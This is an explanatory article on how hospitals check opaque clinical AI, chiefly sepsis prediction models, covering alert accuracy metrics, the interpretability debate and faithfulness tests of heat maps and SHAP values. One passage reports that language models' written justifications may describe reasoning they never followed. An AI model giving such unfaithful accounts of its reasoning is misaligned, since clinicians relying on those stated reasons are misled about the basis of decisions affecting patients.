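# Checking clinical AI whose decisions cannot be fully explained

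## What an opaque clinical model is and what can be checked

A clinical decision support model is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. Some estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, while others mark suspicious areas on scans or analyze doctors' notes. Many are opaque, meaning that the people who use or check them cannot follow the whole route from the patient's data to the output. Researchers can recover parts of that route, which is called partial interpretability. Hospitals can also check a model without tracing the route, by comparing its outputs with what happened to patients.

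Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because early treatment matters so much, many US hospitals run software on every patient's record to detect it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was working in the emergency department when his hospital's system flagged a newly arrived patient, an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Euronews (2025), the hospital's protocol required him to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear that much fluid, and it could end up in her lungs, so he refused the charge nurse's order to give it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid volume.

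The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis, and the alert may well have been correct. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol attached to the alert, and a correct prediction can still lead to a dangerous order.

### From patient records to a score

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) describes in unusual detail how Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego. They trained it on more than 92,000 emergency and intensive care stays. For each hour of each stay they collected 40 variables, mostly vital signs and blood tests, and added recent trends and 72-hour averages to make 108 inputs. They also used a rule to label each hour as septic or not. A patient counted as septic if clinicians drew blood cultures and gave intravenous antibiotics for at least three days,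 and a standard score of organ dysfunction rose by two points or more around the same time.

During training, the network turns a batch of patient-hours into numbers between 0 and 1. An algorithm measures how far those numbers are from the labels and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. The developers repeated this for up to 500 passes, then froze the weights and ran the network on patients who were not in the training data. Developers train and test image models in much the same way, using pixels instead of blood tests and a diagnosis as the label.

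No one writes down a medical reason at any point in this process. For comparison, Shashikumar and colleagues also trained a plain network with the same 108 inputs, a first layer of 40 artificial neurons and a second layer of 25. Each neuron adds up weighted versions of everything in the layer before it and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. That makes 108 × 40 + 40 × 25 = 5,320 weights before the final output. A heart rate of 120 has no fixed effect on the score, because its effect runs through all 40 neurons of the first layer and depends on the other 107 inputs. An engineer could print the full arithmetic for one patient and still understand little about why the model gave that score. In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar also argue that writing out a network's computation does not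 make it interpretable. They define interpretability as the degree to which someone can understand the cause of a prediction.

Simpler models can also be opaque if they are proprietary. Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum that a statistician could read line by line, but it was proprietary and nurses saw only a score. The second version, from 2022, combines many decision trees and recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025.

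COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, gives the nurse slightly more information. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that lists the model's "top reasons", the inputs that most influenced the score. This list is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of the output produced afterwards. The nurse can respond that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify a doctor at once.

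A language model can write out its reasons, but these explain much less than they seem to. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the San Diego group tested one as a supplement to COMPOSER. When a patient's COMPOSER score fell in an uncertain middle band, a language model with 45 billion parameters searched the patient's notes for signs such as fever or low urine output. For each sign, it generated a yes or no with a "concise justification". The team ran every query three times and kept the majority answer, and a separate formula then ranked 19 possible conditions. When the team asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, again with a justification, the system caught 34.4% of septic patients, compared with 72.1% when the model only looked for signs.

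So the worse answers also came with justifications. A language model generates its reasons the way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that they match the computation that produced the yes or no. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that such text may describe plausible reasoning that the model never followed.

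### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a Wall Street Journal story about Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health. The hospital's software had flagged her patient with leukaemia for sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm was not accounting for the leukaemia. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal. Because overriding the alert required a doctor's approval, she drew the blood, and the test came back negative.

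Her complaint contains three different questions:

- What does the model rely on in general? (Does it take leukaemia into account at all?)
- Why did it give this output? (What in this man's record raised his score?)
- Is this output right? (Does he have sepsis?)

The blood test showed whether he had sepsis but left both questions about the model unanswered. More often, people get answers about the model but not about the patient. Imrie and colleagues list four representative questions that clinicians bring to a model: which features it uses, whether it reflects known medical concepts, which earlier patients resemble this one, and how the prediction would change if some characteristic changed. All four are reasonable, but none is about whether the prediction is true.

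Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their example is a maze. If an AI claims that there is a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace it. If the AI instead lists the features of the maze that most influenced it, the person must either solve the maze or take the claim on trust. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Three other results showed the same gain, but the AI's answer and confidence score had achieved it without any explanation. None of the five was a medical task, and a sepsis treatment task was among the results without the gain. Because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known,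 their argument is a good hypothesis with some support but has not been tested.

Knowing what a model relies on helps clinicians decide how much weight to give its output. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a nurse who knows about this input can recognize that a jump in the score after the first dose partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. The score then adds less information than it seems to, but the patient may still be septic, since the doctor may be right. Durak and colleagues cite a starker case, in which models for detecting collapsed lung on chest X-rays rely on the chest drain used to treat it. The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no dependable medical link to it. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to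 distrust a reassuring output for a patient with no drain, but she still has to check the lung herself.

### Measuring how often the output is right

When an alert fires, usually nobody knows yet whether it is correct, but the hospital can find out how often similar alerts have been correct before. Describing this requires a few terms.

The reference standard is the procedure used in a test to determine who had the condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. The decision threshold is the score at which the software raises an alert, and lowering it generally increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is the figure a nurse needs when looking at an alert.

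Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. On a ward where only 20 in 1,000 patients are ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean flagging 16 ill patients and 98 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 14%.

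| | 100 of 1,000 ill | 20 of 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
| Ill patients with no alert | 20 | 4 |

Nothing about the model has changed, yet an alert has gone from nearly a coin toss to roughly one chance in seven. In general, with prevalence *p* (the share of patients who are ill):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

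Real alerts look more like the right-hand column. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran Epic's second model silently over 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts, 2.9% of which involved sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). At a threshold of 9, it caught 82.4% of the septic patients and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the others, for a positive predictive value of 11.4%. They also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies.

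Developers more often advertise the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC measures discrimination across all thresholds and doesn't account for prevalence, so it is useful for comparing models but rather poor for deciding what to do about an alert. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, with the threshold at each set to catch 60% of septic patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and a positive predictive value of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a positive predictive value of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.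 The thresholds also differed, so a score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan, where the threshold was 14, but not at Emory, where it was 37.

Counting results per prediction instead of per hospital stay can change the figures just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same Epic model has a positive predictive value of 14.5% per stay but only about 4% per prediction, which means roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

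Faults in the reference standard affect all of these numbers, and for sepsis those faults are considerable. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same patients against three official definitions and got AUROCs of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires cultures and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as false. A "false" alert may also be useful. Two physicians reviewed 50 of them from the San Diego language-model system and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

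### The partial methods and the checks

Several methods give a partial view of what a model relies on. Heat maps colour the regions of an image that most affected an output, and feature scores rate how much each entry in a patient's record affected it. Written rationales are reasons the model generates for its output. Counterfactuals change a patient's data just enough to alter the output, and related audits remove or swap a suspected shortcut to see whether the output changes. Probes are simple classifiers that test what information a network's internal activations contain. Sparse autoencoders rewrite those activations as a few active features from a large learned set, so people can inspect them.

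Other checks don't require seeing inside the model. Calibration studies compare predicted risks with what happened, and uncertainty estimates identify the patients whose predictions are least reliable. External validation tests the model on patients from a place or time not included in its training data. Reviewers collect the model's errors and look for a pattern, while subgroup analysis reports results separately by age, sex, race or type of hospital. At the bedside, a clinician can examine the patient before acting on the alert, as Hart did. This is the main defence against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Monitoring after deployment repeats the measurements as patients and treatment practices change.

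## Arguments over whether a clinical model must explain itself

A hospital can measure how often an alert is right without knowing how the model produced it. People disagree about whether this measurement is reason enough to act on the alert. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names two opposing answers. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque model's output if the model has passed the kind of tests medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation that lets her understand why the model gave that output. Some writers reject the choice and would replace opaque models with ones people can read. Others would treat explanation as one kind of evidence among several.

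### Validation without explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for validation, starting from how little doctors understand about their own treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Confident theories have sometimes done harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, based on a theory of how the cancer spread that trials eventually showed was wrong.

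*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) reconstructs the rest of London's argument. Knowledge of causes is so patchy that a causal justification for a model's output will often mislead, especially since these models learn associations, not causes. London would therefore judge models like other medical interventions, preferably by randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to receive the intervention or not.

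Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the failings of explanation methods. They argue that current methods are unlikely to produce trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to do both. Holm describes one such failing, which is that a heat map of a lung scan shows which area influenced the model's output but not what about that area did. The clinician has to supply the reason, and she will tend to choose the one she already believes.

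The comparison with drugs has a weak point, though. An aspirin tablet has the same contents in Michigan and Atlanta, but a sepsis score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan and not at Emory. Grote points out that drug effects seen in trials often carry over to ordinary practice (philosophers dispute how often), while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. The new hospital may have different patients, label its data differently or use different cameras. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but it could not grade many images from a Thai hospital because of poor lighting.

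A defender of validation can reply that this is a reason to validate more, and Ghassemi and colleagues ask for testing across as many populations as possible. The reply works, but it concedes that models are not fully comparable to drugs. A successful drug trial supports using the drug in thousands of hospitals, while a successful model trial supports using the model only where conditions resemble those of the trial. Somebody then has to judge which conditions matter, and knowing what the model relies on helps them do so.

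The comparison with drugs also depends on the trials having taken place. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues compare medical AI to a prescription drug that a doctor trusts because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, though she may know nothing about the trials. But they report that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route that requires only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Doctors therefore have much less reason to trust those devices than to trust an approved drug.

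Grote raises two further objections. The first is that good average accuracy does not guarantee a right answer for a particular patient, but the same is true of drugs, whose trials also measure averages. The second is more damaging. A drug acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it, but a decision support model affects the patient only through a clinician who reads the output and decides what to do. Grote argues that London's account leaves the clinician little to do except defer to the model. Babic and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to test the model when its intended users are using it, rather than on its own.

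### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using opaque models for serious decisions. She criticizes the common practice of using a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one and serve as its explanation. She argues that the imitation must sometimes differ from the original, because otherwise the hospital could use the imitation alone. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the clinician does not know which cases those are.

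Even if an explanation always matched the model's answers, it could still be unfaithful, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal record in these data, so the same pattern could appear even if COMPAS never used race directly.

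Rudin wants a model whose form makes it possible to follow, for instance because it has few variables or adds up their separate effects. Readers can also see what it leaves out. With such a model, Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted the sepsis alert for her patient with leukaemia, could have looked up whether the score took leukaemia into account.

The best-known example for this position comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, and one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from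 pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but when the team asked them about the rule, they thought it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home patients with asthma who needed intensive care.

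The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs. They decided against using it because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care, leading the network to rate them as low-risk too. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct the weight by hand.

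Ordinary validation would probably have missed the problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so predictions that asthma patients would survive tended to be correct in the test set too. In the abstract of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to make the team confident in the model. A trial in which the model decided admissions could have exposed the fault, but it would have endangered patients with asthma.

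Defenders of validation can draw another lesson, which is that the model correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and the error was using it to decide who needs that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the original model was correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but says it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment. A careful hospital could have noticed the mismatch without inspecting the model, by asking how treatment had affected the outcomes. That would have given it a reason to distrust the scores in general, but it needed the readable rule to see which patients were in danger.

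### Accuracy, and the problem of images

If readable models were much less accurate, they would harm patients in other ways. Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia problem with a type of model designed to avoid that cost. It has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature (age, say) raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The contributions simply add up. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, a feature that adds one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises the risk to about 23%. Anyone can look at the asthma term, see that it is negative, and set it to zero or redraw it.

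They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many simple models. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the 1990s team had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model performed about as well as the best opaque one (0.783 against 0.784).

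These results support Rudin's claim that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for structured data with meaningful features, such as blood tests and diagnoses. But an interpretable model may still be too large for a person to read in full. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, but the readmission model had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six largest terms for each of three patients. They also warn that the curves show correlations, and that a curve can change when someone adds or removes another feature. Redrawing the asthma curve also takes medical judgement, because the data provide little evidence of how the asthma patients would have fared without intensive care.

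Simple models are harder to use for images, because a pixel has no medical meaning by itself and a short list of weighted pixels would be no use to a radiologist. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do well on structured records but expect them to lose accuracy on images and genetic sequences. Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Grote agrees in part, and distinguishes "strong" interpretability, as in a decision tree, from "moderate" interpretability, which comes from adding readable components to a deep network.

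Grote's test case is a mammography model that Barnett and colleagues built in 2021. It compares the edges of a breast lesion with typical examples that it has learned, partly from radiologists' markings, and highlights the regions it used. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody knows how an unrestricted network would have performed, so it is unclear how much the model's interpretable design lowered its performance. Grote still prefers interpretable models because stable performance across hospitals is worth more than a record benchmark score, though these models have not yet been shown to provide that stability.

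### Explanation as a duty to patients and clinicians

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that explanation is an ethical requirement and not just a way to reduce errors. They derive it from four standard principles of medical ethics:

- Autonomy: a patient can't give informed consent without understandable information. She may also care more about avoiding suffering than about living longer, and needs to know whether the model's goals match hers.
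- Beneficence, the duty to do good: a doctor must be able to judge when to rely on the output and when to adapt it to the patient.
- Non-maleficence, the duty not to harm: leaving out an available explanation takes away a chance to catch a wrong output.
- Justice: knowing which features matter can reveal a bias against some group of patients.

On aspirin, Amann and colleagues agree that much of medicine rests on unexplained experience, but they argue that this does not excuse doing without an explanation where one is possible. They also concede that laboratories can explain the chemistry of a blood test in general but not why a particular sample gave a particular result, and that doctors use the test anyway. They accept that a similarly general explanation may be enough for some uses of AI, depending on the risk. They expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, since random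 ones are much harder to spot.

Babic and colleagues argue that the usual methods of explaining a model do not meet this duty. These methods fit a second algorithm to the model's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the output. Clinicians who read them get what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) raises a similar worry about the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. Clinicians may mistake it for the model's real reasons and rely less on the evidence about the patient.

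Holm replies that simplified accounts can still be genuine explanations. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as points that do not attract each other, which is false, yet it helps people understand how real gases behave. So an explanation can be imperfect, as Rudin says it must be, and still be useful. But this argument gives current methods only limited support. Chemists know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the gas law becomes inaccurate, while a clinician looking at a heat map usually has no guide to when it is unreliable. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

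An explanation of the model may also not give patients what they want. Holm borrows a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate but not why this treatment is likely to work better than the others, so they cannot properly decide together. But her question is mainly about her cancer, and a list showing that tumour size and age contributed most to the ranking would not tell her what she would gain from the larger operation. Grote thinks patients need their clinician to tell them how the model works in general more than they need an explanation of each output.

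Babic and colleagues make one exception. If a model decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they think people are entitled to know the procedure in advance. Even then, they would use an interpretable model from the start rather than accept an explanation produced afterwards, and would give up some accuracy for fairness if necessary.

Legal requirements aside, later work has not settled what explanation a hospital would have to give. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) reports that philosophers still disagree about what counts as an explanation in medicine. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for Britain's health service, treats explanation as an ethical requirement but adds that explanations must communicate uncertainty or they will create false confidence.

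### Permission without a full explanation

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) agree that evidence about a model's inner workings is useful, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition for deployment. A hospital could understand a model completely and still use it for the wrong patients without monitoring the results. They instead propose six conditions for each use of a model, rather than for the model in general. They also rate how well existing rules in several fields meet these conditions, and the last column of the table gives their ratings for US medicine.

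| Condition | What it requires | US medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Domain scope | Real use stays within the authorised purpose | High |
| Independent checks | Someone can check the outputs | High |
| Monitoring | A valid plan exists for detecting failures and drift after release | Low |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | High |
| Contestability | Affected people can obtain reasons and appeal | Medium |
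| Revocation | Triggers and procedures for withdrawal exist in advance | Medium |

For each deployment, a condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six scores. A model that meets five of the six conditions would average 0.83, but its minimum is 0, so it does not get permission. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule so that excellent accuracy cannot make up for missing monitoring.

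Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9.0%) had a prospective study of performance after release, a gap they say would block authorisation under the rule. The figure comes from device documents, so it may miss monitoring that hospitals do themselves. Even so, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to withdraw a large share of the devices now in use, including some that probably help patients. Konrad and colleagues would repair the weakest condition next, which is sensible, but they don't weigh the harm of withholding a useful model in the meantime.

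The contestability condition also reintroduces a need for explanation, since affected people must be able to "obtain reasons". Konrad and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can provide these reasons while the model stays opaque. If so, what Babic and colleagues say about unfaithful explanations applies to this condition too.

Much of their case rests on a comparison with surgeons. Nobody demands a theory of how a surgeon thinks before letting her operate. Medical authorities examine her, limit her to a defined role, monitor her results, hold her liable and can take away her licence. The comparison shows that medicine can reasonably give permission without a full explanation, but it is less helpful as a guide to how much testing a model needs, for several reasons.

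An examination tests a few of a surgeon's skills, and examiners infer the rest because a person who has some of these skills usually has the others. Konrad and colleagues themselves stress that AI abilities don't follow this pattern. They cite an experiment in which consultants did better with AI on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on one that was beyond the AI's abilities. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will do on its next task than of how a surgeon will. A fault in Epic's sepsis model could also affect hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms her own patients. According to Grote, some critics of the human comparison argue that faults in a technical system come from its designers' choices, so people must be able to inspect the technical details.

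Models are in one respect easier to license than doctors, because hospitals can collect much more evidence about them. Dutta and colleagues, for example, ran a sepsis model silently over almost 200,000 hospital encounters, and no one could examine a surgeon that way. Requiring only as much evidence for a model as for a doctor may therefore set the standard too low.

### Disagreements that need evidence

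Several of these disputes depend on factual questions. Amann and colleagues assume that an explanation helps a doctor recognise a wrong output, and the NHS framework relies on the similar assumption that good explanations reduce automation bias. In 2023 Grote knew of no study that had tested the benefit of explanations with medical professionals in realistic clinical settings. Supporters of validation have as much reason to want such studies, because an explanation that improved patients' outcomes in a trial would pass their own test. Supporting Rudin's position for images would require direct comparisons between interpretable and unrestricted networks on the same patients. Konrad and colleagues would need to show that hospitals meeting their six conditions harm fewer patients.

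Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model did, affects nearly all of these questions. An unfaithful heat map or written rationale cannot fulfil a duty to give a patient the reasons for a decision. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes too.

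## Tests of heat maps, feature scores and written rationales

The explanation a clinician gets with a model's output is usually a heat map, a list of feature scores, a few similar earlier cases or a paragraph of reasons. She can judge whether it is plausible (seems reasonable) by looking at it. Testing whether it is faithful (reflects how the model reached its output) takes an experiment, and few researchers run one. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology from 2016 to 2021. Researchers added explanations in 179 of them, but only one team formally measured how good its explanations were.

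Many of these experiments need no clinicians. To interpret the results, it helps to know how each kind of explanation comes about.

### How Grad-CAM colours an X-ray

One of the most common heat maps is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). An image network turns a picture into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, before it computes a score for each diagnosis. Each grid responds to a pattern, and its cells have high values where that pattern is present. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a chest X-ray network whose last stack has 1,024 grids of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

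To explain a pneumonia score, the software works out how much the score would rise if each cell's value rose slightly. This is the gradient. It averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, multiplies every grid by its weight and adds the grids together. Finally it sets negative cells to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it. With *y* for the score, *Z* for the number of cells in a grid and Aₖ for grid *k*:

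αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

If there were only two grids, with weights of 2 and −1, a cell with values of 3 and 1 would get 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and appear bright. A cell with values of 1 and 4 would get 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which becomes zero, so the map doesn't show evidence against pneumonia.

The addition also removes information about which pattern made a cell bright. Some models detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. The drain lies on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, often within a few cells of its edge. A network that recognises drains could therefore produce nearly the same map as one that recognises the edge of the lung, so a heat map on the right organ does not show that the model used the right sign.

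Chapagai and colleagues point out another limit. In networks that average each grid before computing the score, the map's cells add up to the diagnosis score minus a constant, before the negative cells are set to zero. The map is the score spread out over the picture, so a radiologist who treats it as a second opinion is counting the same evidence twice.

### SHAP values for a patient's record

For blood tests and vital signs, the usual explanation is a score for each feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

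Imagine a sepsis model that gives a risk of 5% when it has no information about a patient. With only her lactate, a blood test that often rises in sepsis, it gives 15%. With only her low blood pressure it gives 10%, and with both it gives 40%. How much each feature adds depends on which one the model gets first:

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points | 25 points |
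| Blood pressure first | 30 points | 5 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 20 points | 15 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 35 points, which is the full difference between 5% and 40%. With *n* features, the value for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the features in S. The fraction gives the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature scores like this, only one has a certain set of desirable properties.

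Without the lactate result, the risk would have been 10%, though a nurse could easily take the 20 points for lactate to mean it would have been 20%. Most of the effect comes from the two findings together, and SHAP splits that joint effect equally between them.

The full calculation also takes too long for a real model. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, has 108 inputs, so the calculation would have to cover more than 10³² sets of inputs for each feature. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose shortcuts assume that features are independent and that the model is roughly linear. Lactate and blood pressure are not independent in sick people. When the software fills in missing features as if they were, it runs the model on combinations of values that hardly any patient has, and the outputs affect real patients' SHAP values.

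Even an exact SHAP value describes the model, not the disease. A model that had learned the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data used by Caruana and colleagues would correctly give asthma a negative SHAP value, but a doctor who took that value as a fact about asthma would conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. A SHAP value also depends on the patients used for comparison. Being 70 raises a predicted risk compared with all adults, but may add nothing compared with other patients on a geriatric ward.

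### Similar cases and stated reasons

A retrieval system explains an output by showing images from earlier patients. The network converts the new image into a list of numbers. The software then searches an archive for the images with the closest lists and displays them with their diagnoses. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that radiologists already work by comparing cases, and advises them to check whether the archive represents the kind of patient they are treating.

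The radiologist can see that the retrieved images look similar, but not which feature led the network to place them close together, such as the shape of the lesion or the brand of scanner. An ordinary classifier also doesn't use the archive to compute its score, whereas the mammography model by Barnett and colleagues computes its score from comparisons with learned examples. Retrieved cases are still useful evidence about the patient if their diagnoses are reliable, since the radiologist can make the comparison herself.

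Language models generate both their answers and their written reasons piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The reasons can therefore influence the answer only if they come before it, a format known as chain-of-thought, and even then they may not.

### Scrambling the model's weights

If a heat map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (saliency map is the technical name for these heat maps). They replaced the weights of a network trained on everyday photographs with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until nothing learned was left. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed practically the same throughout.

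Those unchanging maps looked convincing because they traced the outline of the object, but so did the output of a simple edge detector, which has no training. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing about what digits look like.

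Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test with eight methods on chest X-rays, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Five of the eight failed for collapsed lung and two failed for pneumonia. Oddly, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. The two teams used different images and standards. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the weights changed its map as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would, whereas Adebayo's team used several measures of similarity and also judged the maps by eye. The result therefore depends partly on how a team defines "the same map". *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also mentions later work that found important shortcomings in scrambling the weights from the output end.

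Grad-CAM has passed fairly consistently, including in the most recent test. Chapagai and colleagues scrambled only the final classification layer of two chest X-ray networks and compared the maps before and after. The correlations were 0.03 and −0.13, so the maps had almost nothing in common. But a pass shows only that the map has some connection to the model's learned weights, and the map may still leave out most of what mattered to the model's output.

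### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

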